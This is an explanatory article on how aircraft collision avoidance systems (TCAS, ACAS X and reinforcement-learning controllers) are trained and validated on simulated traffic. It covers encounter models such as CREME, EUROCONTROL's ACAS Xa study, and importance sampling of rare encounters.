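# Does simulated traffic represent real airspace? Training and verifying reinforcement-learning collision avoidance for aircraft

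## Why collision avoidance controllers are trained and tested in simulation

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, when one is about to come too close, instructs the pilot or autopilot to climb, descend or turn. It is the last of three layers of protection. The first is flight planning, which assigns eastbound aircraft to odd thousands of feet and westbound aircraft to even ones. The second is air traffic controllers and pilots, who keep aircraft apart by radar, radio and eyesight. The automatic system acts only when both have failed, usually within the final minute before a potential collision. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), in wide use since the mid-1990s, or its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Engineers tune and test such systems largely on simulated traffic, and a newer kind of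 controller learns by trial and error entirely in simulation. Confidence in any of these systems therefore depends on how closely the simulated traffic resembles real traffic.

### One encounter, second by second

In an invented example, two jets at about 31,000 ft are flying towards each other at a combined 900 knots, or a quarter of a nautical mile every second. Engineers call the aircraft under control the ownship, the other the intruder, and the stretch of flight in which they come close an encounter. A mistaken clearance has put the intruder only 50 ft above the ownship. The example's ranges and warning times come from EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), a handbook from the European air traffic organisation.

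- 56 seconds before closest approach, 14 nautical miles apart: the intruder enters nominal tracking range. The ownship's TCAS interrogates the intruder's transponder, computes the distance from the time the reply takes, and reads the altitude in the reply.
- 48 seconds, 12 miles: TCAS issues a traffic alert. The crew look for the other aircraft but do not manoeuvre.
- 35 seconds, just under 9 miles: TCAS issues a resolution advisory, the manoeuvre to fly. It has projected both paths forward, found that descending gives more room than climbing, and selected the gentlest descent that gives enough, 1,500 ft per minute. If the intruder also has TCAS, the two units exchange messages so that the intruder does not descend too.
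- 30 seconds: after a five-second delay the pilot pushes the nose down, accelerating at a quarter of g.
- 27 seconds: the ownship reaches its target rate, 25 ft per second.
- Closest approach: the ownship has lost about 710 ft and passes some 760 ft beneath the intruder.

If neither aircraft had maneuvered, the vertical gap would have stayed at 50 ft. If they had also passed within 500 ft of each other horizontally, the encounter would have been a near mid-air collision (NMAC), which means that two aircraft are within 100 ft vertically and 500 ft horizontally at the same moment. According to the review by Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, this measure is convenient because a simulator can treat each aircraft as a point and ignore its shape. Fewer than one NMAC in ten would be an actual collision. Researchers have proposed smaller volumes for small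 drones.

The standard safety measure, the risk ratio, compares NMACs with and without the system:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{NMAC in an encounter, with the system})}{P(\text{NMAC in an encounter, without it})}$$

A risk ratio of zero would mean a perfect system and 100% a useless one. Katz and colleagues estimate that TCAS reduces risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and about 62 when both have it and both crews follow its instructions. Those factors correspond to risk ratios of about 12.5% and 1.6%.

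The estimates come from *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009), which simulated 500,000 encounters drawn from a probability model of American traffic. Version 7.0 had a risk ratio of 12.46% with TCAS on one aircraft and 1.61% with it on both, compared with 12.29% and 1.59% for version 7.1. About 0.3% of the simulated encounters ended in an NMAC without TCAS, so 100,000 encounters would produce roughly 300 NMACs with no system aboard, 40 with version 7.1 on one aircraft, and 5 with it on both. The ratio also includes NMACs that happened only because TCAS intervened, which account for about 0.31 of the 1.59 percentage points.

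### The decision problem

TCAS chooses its advisories using hand-written rules. ACAS X and the learning controllers instead start from a Markov decision process, a mathematical statement of the task that has four parts.

The state is a short list of numbers describing the encounter. For climb and descent advisories, ACAS X uses the relative altitude of the two aircraft, their vertical rates, the previous advisory, and τ, the time until they lose horizontal separation. For turn advisories, it uses the intruder's range and bearing, the difference in heading, both speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

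The actions are the available advisories, including no advisory at all.

The transition model, T, gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. In ACAS X, it includes random intruder accelerations that average zero and a random delay before the pilot responds.

The reward attaches a large penalty to a collision state and small ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

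A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, and the best policy collects the highest expected total reward. If Q(s, a) stands for the expected total after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, then

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Suppose, as an invented example, that the penalty is 1 for an NMAC and 0.01 for an advisory. If the risk of an NMAC is 10% with no advisory and 2% with a climb advisory, the expected rewards are −0.10 and −0.03, so the policy issues the advisory. If the risks are 0.5% and 0.1%, the expected rewards are −0.005 and −0.011, so the policy issues no advisory even though climbing would be slightly safer. Designers accept this because needless alerts distract crews and lead them to distrust the system.

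### Three ways to get a controller

If T is known, dynamic programming can solve the equation exactly on a grid of states. It starts at τ = 0, where the outcome is known, and works backwards one time step at a time, storing a value for every state and action. These values form the ACAS X logic table. In flight, the system looks up the stored values, weights them by how likely each state is given noisy sensor readings, and selects the best action. The ACAS X family includes ACAS Xa for airliners, ACAS Xu for larger drones, ACAS sXu for smaller drones, and ACAS Xr for helicopters. ACAS Xa is accepted in Europe, but the other versions had no approval there as of April 2025.

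The optimisation needs only the transition model, not simulated flights. Developers use simulation afterwards. Katz and colleagues describe a 15-month cycle in which developers ran simulated encounters, measured the results and adjusted the logic.

Perotto calculates in *Using Deep RL to Improve the ACAS-Xu Policy* that the lookup table for the ACAS Xu turn logic covers about 472 million states, each with five possible actions, and so stores some 2.4 billion values. Researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce such tables in roughly a thousandth of the space. HCAS and VCAS are research versions of these networks, for horizontal and vertical advisories respectively. The networks learn from the table's values by supervised learning, without any new traffic. They keep the assumptions of the table's transition model and add copying errors, so engineers have to test them again.

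*Reinforcement learning.* Here the controller starts without a table and often without an explicit T. It acts in a simulator, receives a reward r, sees the next state s′, and corrects its estimate. In the simplest version, Q-learning, the correction is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

where α sets the size of each correction and γ discounts later rewards. A single simulated outcome takes the place of the sum over all possible ones. Deep reinforcement learning stores Q, or the policy itself, in a neural network. Perotto proposes this for ACAS Xu because it avoids the grid, can handle several intruders at once and can choose turns and climbs together. Katz and colleagues are cooler about it, calling such methods often brittle and in need of careful tuning.

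Reinforcement learning depends more on realistic simulated traffic than dynamic programming does. Dynamic programming computes a value for every cell of its grid, including cells that aircraft rarely enter. A reinforcement learner improves mainly in the situations its simulator produces, and its network must extrapolate to those the simulator almost never produces. Unrealistic traffic can therefore undermine both the training and the testing of a learned policy, while for an ACAS X table it can undermine the testing.

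### Why the sky cannot supply the data

Katz and colleagues estimate that jet transports collide in mid-air about once in 650 million flight hours. The world's jets fly a little over 75 million hours a year, which implies one collision roughly every nine years. (The January 2025 collision between a regional jet and an army helicopter over Washington came after a nine-year gap.) Collisions are therefore too rare to train or test a controller on.

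NMACs are more common, but still too rare to collect in useful numbers. The rates that Espindle and colleagues computed for two TCAS-equipped aircraft whose crews follow its advisories imply one NMAC in about 1.2 million flight hours. Collecting a hundred would take more than a year and a half of the world's jet traffic, and the count would have to restart after any change to the software. Recorded advisories are no better a source. EUROCONTROL reports 1,242 valid initial advisories in a year of radar data from the busiest part of Europe, which covered just over 9 million flight hours, or one advisory every 7,250 hours. The aircraft passed within 400 ft vertically and 0.4 nautical miles horizontally in only 1.1% of cases, about a dozen events, and those limits are far looser than the definition of an NMAC.

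Even many close calls would not be enough to calculate the risk ratio, which compares the same encounters with and without the system. Each real encounter happens only once, but a simulator can replay the same two flight paths with TCAS switched off, with a new version, or with a pilot who does nothing.

Test pilots fly scripted encounters, but only ones that keep the aircraft safely apart throughout, so flight tests cannot cover the dangerous cases. Reinforcement learning faces a more basic obstacle, because a learner has to try actions whose results it does not know. One common scheme picks a random action a fixed fraction of the time, and early in training most of the deliberate choices are bad too. The learner has to turn into the intruder many times to learn that doing so is a mistake.

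### Rare cases, and two ways for data to be good

Since the encounters have to be generated, someone must choose which ones to include. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, defines terms for this in Issue 02 of its guidance on machine learning. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a learned component is meant to work, specified as parameters with their ranges, distributions and dependencies. An edge case is a situation in which one parameter has a rare value, and a corner case is one in which at least two do.

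Most pairs of jets in an encounter close at hundreds of knots, so an intruder that drifts in from alongside at 20 knots is an edge case. Such slow closures are difficult for TCAS because it alerts mainly on time remaining. At 20 knots, the aircraft take 90 seconds to close half a mile, which is outside the usual alert window even though they are already near each other. The TCAS logic therefore includes an extra distance check for slow closures. If the same intruder also descends at 5,000 ft per minute, the encounter is a corner case because both the closing speed and the vertical rate are rare.

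Both definitions depend on how rare a situation is, not how dangerous it is. They also miss some rare combinations of ordinary values. In a domain that covers both helicopters and jets, neither a height of 500 ft nor a speed of 450 knots is rare, since the first is ordinary for helicopters and the second for jets. An intruder with both at once would be very unusual, yet under EASA's wording it is neither an edge case nor a corner case. The ODD has to deal with such combinations through the dependencies it specifies between parameters.

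EASA also separates two virtues of a data set. Data are representative when the distribution of their key characteristics is similar to that of the intended application. They are complete when they sufficiently cover the entire space of the ODD. Suppose an ODD has just two parameters, whether the intruder closes fast or slowly and whether it flies level or not, and two teams each assemble 100 encounters:

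| Encounter | Share in real operation | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast closure, level intruder | 68.6% | 69 | 25 |
| Fast closure, climbing or descending intruder | 29.4% | 30 | 25 |
| Slow closure, level intruder | 1.4% | 1 | 25 |
| Slow closure, climbing or descending intruder | 0.6% | 0 | 25 |

Set A reflects the mix of encounters in real airspace but contains none of the kind in the table's last row. Set B includes all four kinds, but not in realistic proportions. If a controller allows an NMAC in 1% of encounters of the first three kinds and in 40% of the last, its true overall rate is about 1.2%. Testing on set A gives an estimate of 1%, which is nearly right, but doesn't reveal the controller's weakness in the last kind of encounter. Testing on set B reveals the weakness, but averaging the results without correcting for the proportions gives nearly 11%. Set A's omission is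 common, since more than half of all random samples of 100 encounters would include none of the last kind.

Adding parameters increases the number of empty cells. The American TCAS estimates come from a model based on 393,077 recorded encounters. Even if each encounter lasted a minute and every second fell in a different cell of the ACAS Xu turn table, they would cover only 5% of the cells.

### Where a simulator can go wrong

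Simulated traffic may contain the wrong mix of encounters. Espindle and colleagues compared their results on American traffic with earlier ones from a European model. Against an intruder without TCAS, version 7.0 had a risk ratio of 12.46% on the American traffic and 23.1% on the European, so the same software looked nearly twice as bad. This was despite the finer altitude reports from intruders in the European runs, which should have helped. One reason they offer is that TCAS performs less well against an intruder that is changing height, and only 35% to 55% of aircraft in the European encounters flew level, compared with 60% to 75% in the American ones. That difference can't explain the whole gap. On American traffic the risk ratio was 10.81% against level intruders and 16.10% against the rest, so changing the proportions of those two groups could not raise it above 16.10%.

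The simulation may also misrepresent how aircraft and people behave. The pilot in the opening example waits five seconds and then pushes at exactly a quarter of g, as the international standard assumes. EUROCONTROL found that real crews were following only 55% of initial advisories correctly after eight seconds. When one of two equipped crews ignores its advisory, the risk ratio for version 7.1 rises from 1.59% to 9.61%. Over Überlingen in 2002, one crew followed the controller's instruction against its TCAS advisory, and the two aircraft collided. For ACAS X, a wrong assumption about behaviour can enter both the transition model that produced the table and the simulator that tests it. If both share the same wrong assumption, the test will not reveal it.

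Finally, simulated sensors may provide more data than real ones, or more accurate data. Real transponders give altitude in steps of 25 or 100 ft. Bearing estimates are poor, and their errors persist from one second to the next, so averaging does not remove them. In crowded airspace, TCAS units reduce their transmissions to avoid interfering with one another, which can shrink the tracking range from 14 nautical miles to about 4.5. At the closing speed of the two jets above, that would leave 18 seconds of warning instead of the 35 the advisory needed, though traffic near busy airports flies slower. Some published figures omit sensor performance entirely. For example, EUROCONTROL quotes a risk ratio of 4.9% for TCAS version 7.1 but labels it a "logic risk ratio", which covers only the avoidance logic.

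## The case for simulated traffic built from flight records

Real airspace produces many ordinary encounters between aircraft but too few dangerous ones. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American research centre, developed a way to count how aircraft behave in recorded encounters and generate millions of new encounters from the counts. The result is an encounter model, a probability model of how aircraft behave near one another. EUROCONTROL adapted the method for Europe. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2009) argue in *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* that a new avoidance system needs rigorous testing on such simulated encounters before anyone flies with it.

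The builders argue that if a generator produces each kind of encounter as often as radars recorded it, its output should be representative in EASA's sense by construction, and nobody has to decide case by case what looks realistic. The method also produces enough encounters to measure small changes in risk. Dean, del Hierro Mosteiro and colleagues (2022), in *Description of Collision Avoidance Fast-time Evaluator (CAFE) Revised Encounter Model for Europe*, estimate that detecting a change of a fraction of a percent in the risk ratio requires about 1,000 mid-air collisions. Simulating whole flights at ten times real speed until that many occurred would take roughly a thousand years. An encounter model skips the uneventful flying, so it can simulate centuries' worth of close encounters in a few hours.

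The builders can also cite TCAS and ACAS X as precedents. Katz and colleagues, of Stanford University and Lincoln Laboratory, note that both systems have passed rigorous validation and become international standards.

### From radar tracks to tables of counts

To build the European model, CREME, for example, developers collected over 12 million flight hours of radar data from six air navigation providers, which together control traffic over nine countries. Nearly all of the data dates from 2015 and 2016.

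A coarse filter found about 1.6 million pairs of aircraft that came near each other. The model's builders then discarded false pairs, such as one aircraft whose track the radar had split in two, and deliberate ones, such as military aircraft flying together. The model was meant to represent flight without any avoidance system, but many of the recorded aircraft carried TCAS, and crews that obeyed its advisories changed their paths. Where the radar had also received the advisory, an algorithm removed the crew's response from the track. Finally, the builders fitted smooth curves through the radar points to get each aircraft's position and speed each second.

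For each encounter, they noted the situation at closest approach: the vertical and horizontal distances, the altitude band, the angle between the two paths, and each aircraft's class, speed, acceleration, turn rate and vertical rate. They also noted whether each aircraft was under air traffic control. They divided the range of each variable into bins and counted the encounters in each bin.

A Bayesian network ties these counts together. It is a diagram of which variables depend directly on which others, with a table of probabilities for each variable. The probability of a complete situation is the product of the table entries:

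$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

A variable's parents are the variables it directly depends on. In CREME, vertical distance is a parent of horizontal distance, so the model draws the vertical distance first and then draws the horizontal distance given that value. In one version of the model, 64,764 recorded encounters had a vertical distance between 1,450 and 1,950 ft, and in 15,765 of those the horizontal distance was between 2 and 3 nautical miles. When the model draws that vertical bin, it therefore gives that horizontal bin a probability of 24%. Dependencies like this one prevent unrealistic combinations. A generator that drew every variable independently would eventually put a piston-engined aircraft at 40,000 ft, whereas CREME caps that class at 23,500 ft.

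The Bayesian network covers only the instant of closest approach. A second set of tables, a dynamic Bayesian network, gives the probability of each vertical rate, turn rate and acceleration in the next second, given the current state. In CREME, the vertical rate also depends on the distance to the nearest standard flight level, so generated aircraft tend to level off where controllers would want them to.

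### One draw from the model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computer generates a single encounter. It begins at closest approach and works outwards in time.

1. Of every 1,000 recorded encounters, 40 had a vertical distance below 200 ft. The computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.031. That is below 0.04, so the encounter falls in this bin, and a second random number sets the distance at 60 ft.
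2. Given that vertical distance, it draws a horizontal distance of 300 ft. The encounter is therefore an NMAC unless an avoidance system changes it.
3. It draws an altitude of 34,000 ft, paths that cross at 90 degrees, and speeds of 440 and 410 knots. The lower aircraft is flying level. The upper one is descending at 1,800 ft per minute, or 30 ft per second.
4. It steps back one second. For an aircraft descending at this rate, the movement table gives a 92% chance that the rate was the same a second earlier, a 5% chance that it was 20 ft per second and a 3% chance that it was 40. The random number is 0.47, so the rate stays the same and the upper aircraft was 30 ft higher.
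5. It repeats this step 59 times. The rate stays at 30 ft per second for the first 20 steps back, then drops to 20 and remains there for the other 40. A minute before closest approach, the upper aircraft was therefore 60 + 600 + 800 = 1,460 ft above the lower one.
6. It steps forward from closest approach in the same way for about ten seconds.

Played forwards, this encounter has one aircraft descending gently towards another and then steepening its descent. No radar recorded this exact encounter, but every step in it has a recorded frequency. A simulator can fly it once with TCAS, once with ACAS Xa and once with neither. Users can also sample close passes far more often than they occur, provided they give those results proportionally less weight.

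Very few recorded aircraft passed within 500 ft of each other horizontally, so for the safety version, CREME's builders took all encounters that passed within half a nautical mile (about 3,000 ft) and moved them inside 500 ft. They assumed that only luck had kept those aircraft further apart. This is defensible for TCAS and ACAS Xa, which order only climbs and descents and so hardly alter the horizontal distance. It is less secure if some of those aircraft stayed further apart because a controller had turned one of them or a pilot had seen the other. The builders dropped the assumption in the version for remotely piloted aircraft, whose avoidance systems may also order turns.

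### Aircraft that react to each other, and aircraft that do not

CREME is a correlated model, meaning that it samples the two aircraft jointly. Correlated models cover encounters in which both aircraft have transponders and at least one is in contact with air traffic control. The movements of the two aircraft are related because a controller will probably have noticed the conflict and told a pilot to turn or stop climbing before any automatic system alerts. The original correlated model is the American one described in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008). It supplied the traffic for the American TCAS estimates in the previous section.

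An uncorrelated model draws each aircraft's movements separately, and the simulator then places the two aircraft on paths that bring them close. This suits aircraft that fly by visual rules without a controller's help. Such traffic matters because airlines do only part of the flying. On an average day in 2006, air carriers flew more than 50,000 hours in American airspace, and private aircraft and air taxis flew another 74,000, according to Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System*.

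Lincoln Laboratory based its *Uncorrelated encounter model of the National Airspace System version 1.0* on radar tracks of aircraft transmitting code 1200, the American transponder code for visual flight. The laboratory compared these with tracks of aircraft that have no transponder and appear on radar only as echoes. It concluded that the model could also represent conventional aircraft without transponders. Unconventional aircraft fly differently and needed a separate model.

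The choice between a correlated and an uncorrelated model affects how difficult the test is. Suppose a controller tells one aircraft to stop its climb 1,000 ft below another. A correlated model can reproduce how often pairs of aircraft end up exactly that far apart. In an uncorrelated model, that spacing would arise only by coincidence, and many more pairs would continue towards each other.

### Thirty billion flight hours of ACAS Xa

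EUROCONTROL used CREME to decide whether ACAS Xa was fit to join TCAS in European airspace. Its *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes nine million generated safety encounters, the equivalent of about 30 billion flight hours. At today's rate, the world's jets would need 400 years to fly that many hours. The simulations took about three months on cloud computers.

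Without any avoidance system, the simulated traffic would have produced 3,835 NMACs after weighting. The risk ratios below assume perfect sensors. With ADS-B, an aircraft regularly broadcasts its position by radio, and ACAS Xa can use these broadcasts to track it.

| Encounters | TCAS 7.1 | ACAS Xa, intruder with ADS-B | ACAS Xa, intruder without ADS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All encounters, crews obey | 4.9% | 3.7% | 4.2% |
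| Both aircraft have a system, one crew ignores it | 3.9% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Both have a system and obey it, 5,000 to 13,500 ft | 0.36% | 0.40% | 0.46% |

Across all encounters, the ratios correspond to about 188 remaining NMACs with TCAS and between 142 and 161 with ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa also interrupted crews less. Resolution advisories fell from 1,624 to 638 when EUROCONTROL replayed recorded encounters from the 12 million flight hours.

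The last row of the table shows the opposite result. EUROCONTROL traced the difference to vertical chases, in which one aircraft climbs or descends after another. In some of these, ACAS Xa issued a level-off advisory that took the aircraft through the other's altitude and caused an NMAC. Detecting such a small difference required 6.6 million of the nine million encounters. In the same altitude band, total risk was 39% higher with ACAS Xa than with TCAS, at 94% confidence, when sensor errors were the largest that the standards allow and intruders had no ADS-B.

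ACAS Xa was also more likely than TCAS to give no corrective advisory. It gave none in 13 of the 86 very close encounters in the radar recordings, compared with 2 for TCAS. The European criteria allowed no more than 5%. Expert groups accepted the result in exchange for fewer alerts, because the encounters without an advisory were slow convergences that added little collision risk.

ACAS Xa fully or partly met seven of the ten top-priority criteria, at least partly missed two, and did not differ significantly from TCAS on the tenth. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting it. It argued that, in the altitude band where ACAS Xa did worse, it is at most 0.1 percentage points worse than TCAS when both crews obey but 1.8 points better when one does not, so it is better overall if more than one pilot in 18 ignores an advisory. The figures for real crews in the previous section suggest that well over one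 in 18 do.

EUROCONTROL wrote the report for EASA. In *Implementation of the regulatory needs in support of the SESAR deployment* (2024), EASA then treated ACAS Xa as validated for European airspace and proposed letting airlines use it voluntarily. Most of the evidence for the avoidance logic came from simulated traffic, while the evidence for the tracking software came from tens of thousands of flight hours of data, often from flight trials.

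### How the builders checked the traffic

To check the software, Dean and colleagues first generated encounters, fitted a new model to them and compared it statistically with the original model. They wanted to confirm that extraction and generation were inverse operations. Controllers and other operational experts checked samples for anything implausible. The team then plotted 20,000 generated encounters against the recorded ones, variable by variable, and judged the distributions reasonably representative.

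That last comparison is weaker than it may appear, because the generator drew from tables built from the same recorded encounters. The distributions at closest approach should therefore match unless the software is faulty. A stronger test would fit the model to some of the recordings and compare its output with the rest, but Dean and colleagues report no such test.

Level-offs were a harder test for the model because no table stores them directly, so they have to arise from dozens of successive draws. TCAS treats an aircraft climbing quickly towards a level 1,000 ft below another aircraft as a threat until it starts to level off, which causes many unwanted advisories. The team classified over 4,000 recorded encounters and compared them with generated ones. Overall, CREME produced too few level-offs, as had its European predecessor. An RL controller trained on these encounters would have too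 few cases from which to learn not to intervene.

Six outside organisations also examined CREME encounters, several of them in their own simulators. A review by the French company Egis Avia led to improvements in the proportion of level-offs, and one by Lincoln Laboratory led to a reduction in extreme climb and descent rates. Honeywell ran 1.2 million encounters with two versions of ACAS X and had no complaints about the encounters' realism. Agreement between simulators reduces the chance that a programming error in one of them produced the results. It is weaker evidence that the traffic is realistic, because all six organisations received encounters from the same generator.

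In a more revealing check from the ACAS Xa study, EUROCONTROL ran TCAS and ACAS Xa on 1,628 recorded encounters and on 200,000 generated by a version of CREME that includes wider misses. EUROCONTROL used these runs for operational questions, such as how often crews receive advisories. The table gives the change when ACAS Xa replaces TCAS.

| Measure | Recorded encounters | Generated encounters |
|---|---|---|
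| All advisories | −60% | −45% |
| Advisories despite wide horizontal spacing, both aircraft equipped | −85% | −87% |
| Advisories that later strengthen, both aircraft equipped | −84% | −85% |
| Advisories that reverse direction, intruder unequipped | +113% | +37% |
| Deviations of more than 300 ft, intruder unequipped | +39% | −31% |
| Level-offs through the intruder's altitude, intruder unequipped | +400% | −26% |

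The two columns agree almost exactly in the second and third rows. In the first row they differ in size, possibly because the model generates too few level-offs, where ACAS Xa reduces alerts the most. In the last two rows they differ in direction, although the results in both columns have at least 95% statistical confidence.

EUROCONTROL preferred the recordings for data on the deviations because they offer "less scope for introducing distortions", and it advised against trusting the model's figures, however significant. The last row matters at least as much because level-offs through the intruder's altitude caused the extra NMACs between 5,000 and 13,500 ft. In the recordings, such level-offs sometimes reduced the vertical distance between the aircraft but never led to an NMAC.

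The risk ratios came from CREME's safety version, so these disagreements do not directly discredit them. But that version is built by the same method, and there are too few recorded close calls to check it in the same way. The disagreements also show that such traffic is representative by construction only in the variables and dependencies that the builders put into the tables. It does not necessarily reproduce the patterns that form over a whole minute of flight, and an avoidance system responds to those patterns.

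### The limits the builders state, and their replies

CREME generates encounters between only two aircraft, so it cannot show what happens when a descent away from one aircraft leads towards a third. EUROCONTROL replies that fewer than 1% of observed advisories involve two intruders at once, and that only one recorded case involved three, all of them military. These cases are too few to fit a reliable model, so the agency relied on American simulations of multi-aircraft encounters, in which ACAS Xa did better than TCAS. It acknowledged that nobody knows how representative the simulated encounters are.

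The rarity of encounters with several intruders only partly justifies leaving them out when a system performs so well against single intruders. In an invented example, a system has a risk ratio of 0.2% against one intruder and 20% against two. If two-intruder encounters make up 1% of the total and would be just as dangerous without the system, the overall ratio is about 0.4%, twice what the pairwise model would show. EUROCONTROL has since done more on this, and its *CAFÉ evaluator* lists a multi-aircraft model among the four the agency has built. As of 2022, Dean and colleagues were making such encounters by combining pairs and had not yet matched their frequency to that of real ones.

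The builders had no recorded encounters with remotely piloted aircraft, so they added circling, racetrack and back-and-forth search patterns to imitate how such aircraft loiter. They also assumed, until real data arrive, that these aircraft get into conflicts in much the same way as those with a pilot on board. The missing data hardly affect the ACAS Xa study, which concerned conventional traffic, but they matter a good deal for avoidance systems on drones.

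The tables link the two aircraft at closest approach, but synchronise them too little in the seconds before and after it. Two real aircraft under one controller often level off together, 1,000 ft apart, whereas the generator produces this only if successive draws happen to combine that way. Dean and colleagues suggest that this may be why CREME leads to fewer level-off advisories than real traffic, and they planned to change the movement tables. In the ACAS Xa study, the replayed recordings partly compensated for this because they contain real level-offs.

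EUROCONTROL also describes a more general gap, the "black swan", which is a type of encounter that nobody has recorded or modelled but that could dominate the risk of a very good system. For example, the earlier European model did not adequately represent encounters like the Überlingen collision, in which both aircraft descended from the same level. Version 7.0 of TCAS performed very poorly in these encounters. EUROCONTROL responded by building SA01, a model that generates only encounters of this type. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that develops air traffic technology, lists SA01 among the safety models used for ACAS Xa. On an updated version of SA01, ACAS Xa cut the risk by about 70% compared with TCAS 7.1. SA01 is effective for this type of encounter, but it took accidents and near-accidents to draw attention to the problem.

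Generating more encounters does not help with such gaps. A 99% confidence level means the difference between two systems is unlikely to be due to random sampling, assuming the model is accurate. EUROCONTROL therefore advises against distinguishing between risk ratios that differ by 0.1 percentage points or less. By that standard, ACAS Xa's overall improvement, from 4.9% to 4.2% or better, is clear, but its deficit between 5,000 and 13,500 ft is too small to count, even though it is statistically significant.

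Traffic also changes after the tables are built. Controllers at the Maastricht centre, which handles the upper airspace over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and part of Germany, listed what had changed since the earlier European models. Cruising above 39,000 ft had gone from exceptional to common, some airlines descended more slowly than controllers had once expected, and the number of navigation points in the centre's system had risen from about 2,000 to nearly 9,000 in ten years. CREME updated the records to 2016 but did not model future operations. EUROCONTROL noted that total traffic in 2022 was still comparable to that in the records because of the pandemic, although similar volume does not guarantee similar behaviour.

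Its main safeguard against changing traffic and unrecorded encounters was focused monitoring of ACAS Xa after approval, starting on the system's first day in European service. Experience with TCAS supported this advice, since two recent faults in how new units tracked other aircraft had escaped careful validation and took more than a year to find and correct.

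## The case for searching out rare and dangerous encounters

In simulated traffic equivalent to 30 billion flight hours, EUROCONTROL counted at most 161 NMACs when aircraft carried ACAS Xa and crews followed its instructions. Nearly all the other encounters ended safely, so researchers can learn little from them about how the system fails. Some researchers therefore deliberately make simulated traffic unrepresentative by concentrating on encounters that end in an NMAC or come close to one. If they need a realistic estimate of the risk, they correct for the distortion afterwards.

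Ordinary situations can also hide faults by outnumbering the dangerous ones. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) compared five neural networks with the ACAS Xu tables they compress. In states where the table's advisory is a turn, the networks matched it only 57% to 70% of the time, and they did better where the table contains no instruction to turn. An overall average would hide this weakness. If nine states in ten needed no manoeuvre, and a network matched the table in 99% of those but only 60% of the rest, its overall score would still be 95%. Reinforcement learning has the same imbalance if most training encounters need no manoeuvre.

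### What plain sampling costs

Monte Carlo simulation estimates a probability by running many randomly drawn encounters and counting the outcomes. If the true probability of an NMAC is p, then n independent encounters will produce np NMACs on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1−p)). When p is small, the relative error is

$$\frac{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}{np}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Precision therefore depends on the number of NMACs, regardless of how many encounters are safe. An error of 10% requires np = 100, so if p is 10⁻⁹, the simulator must run 10¹¹ encounters. Katz and colleagues say that billions of encounters are needed at this probability, but four billion would produce only about four NMACs and an error of 50%. At the pace of EUROCONTROL's ACAS Xa simulations, 10¹¹ encounters would take about 2,800 years.

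A probability of 10⁻⁹ is an extreme case, and NMACs are more common than that in the output of encounter models. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) quotes tests in which TCAS had an NMAC probability of 0.022% on encounters from the American correlated model. Estimating that probability to within 10% takes about 460,000 encounters, which is easily feasible. On SA01, the model of Überlingen-type encounters, the probability was 4.1%, and about 2,300 encounters would be enough. Choosing a dangerous type of encounter reduces the number needed by a factor of nearly 200. But the resulting estimate applies only to that type, and the overall risk also depends on how often that type occurs.

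### Sampling dangerous cases and correcting for it

Importance sampling provides the correction. Let m(x) be the probability that the encounter model gives to encounter x, and let f(x) be 1 if x ends in an NMAC and 0 if it does not. The simulator draws its encounters from a different distribution, q, which favours dangerous ones, and gives each NMAC a weight of m(x)/q(x):

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{m(x_i)}{q(x_i)},\qquad x_i\sim q$$

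If q produces a certain encounter 1,000 times as often as the model would, an NMAC in that encounter counts as a thousandth of one. The average comes out right because q cancels:

$$\sum_x q(x)\,f(x)\,\frac{m(x)}{q(x)}=\sum_x f(x)\,m(x)=p$$

The only condition is that q gives a nonzero probability to every encounter that could end in an NMAC. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) extends importance sampling to aviation software that is slow to simulate. It fits a fast statistical approximation to a small number of real runs, then does the sampling on the approximation.

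The difficulty is choosing q. The ideal choice, q*, would draw only encounters that end in an NMAC, in the proportions the model gives them. But as *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) points out, nobody can sample from q* directly, because writing it down requires the very probability that the simulation is meant to find. The cross-entropy method approaches q* in rounds. It starts from a family of distributions with adjustable parameters θ and looks for the member closest to q*:

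$$\theta^*=\arg\min_\theta \sum_x q^*(x)\,\log\frac{q^*(x)}{q(x;\theta)}$$

In an invented example, the model uses a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 ft per second for an intruder's vertical rate towards the ownship. An NMAC happens whenever that rate exceeds 32 ft per second.

1. The computer draws 1,000 encounters from the model. None ends in an NMAC.
2. It selects the 100 with the smallest miss distances. Their rates average 17 ft per second.
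3. It moves the centre of the curve to 17 and draws another 1,000.
4. It again selects the closest passes, weights them by m(x)/q(x), and moves the curve again. After a few rounds, the centre settles near 35, and most encounters end in an NMAC.
5. It computes the estimate. An NMAC at 40 ft per second is now common in the sample, but the model gives it only 0.00038 times the density that the new curve does. It therefore counts as 0.00038 of an NMAC.

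Researchers have used this method to estimate failure probabilities for aircraft collision avoidance systems, according to *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020).

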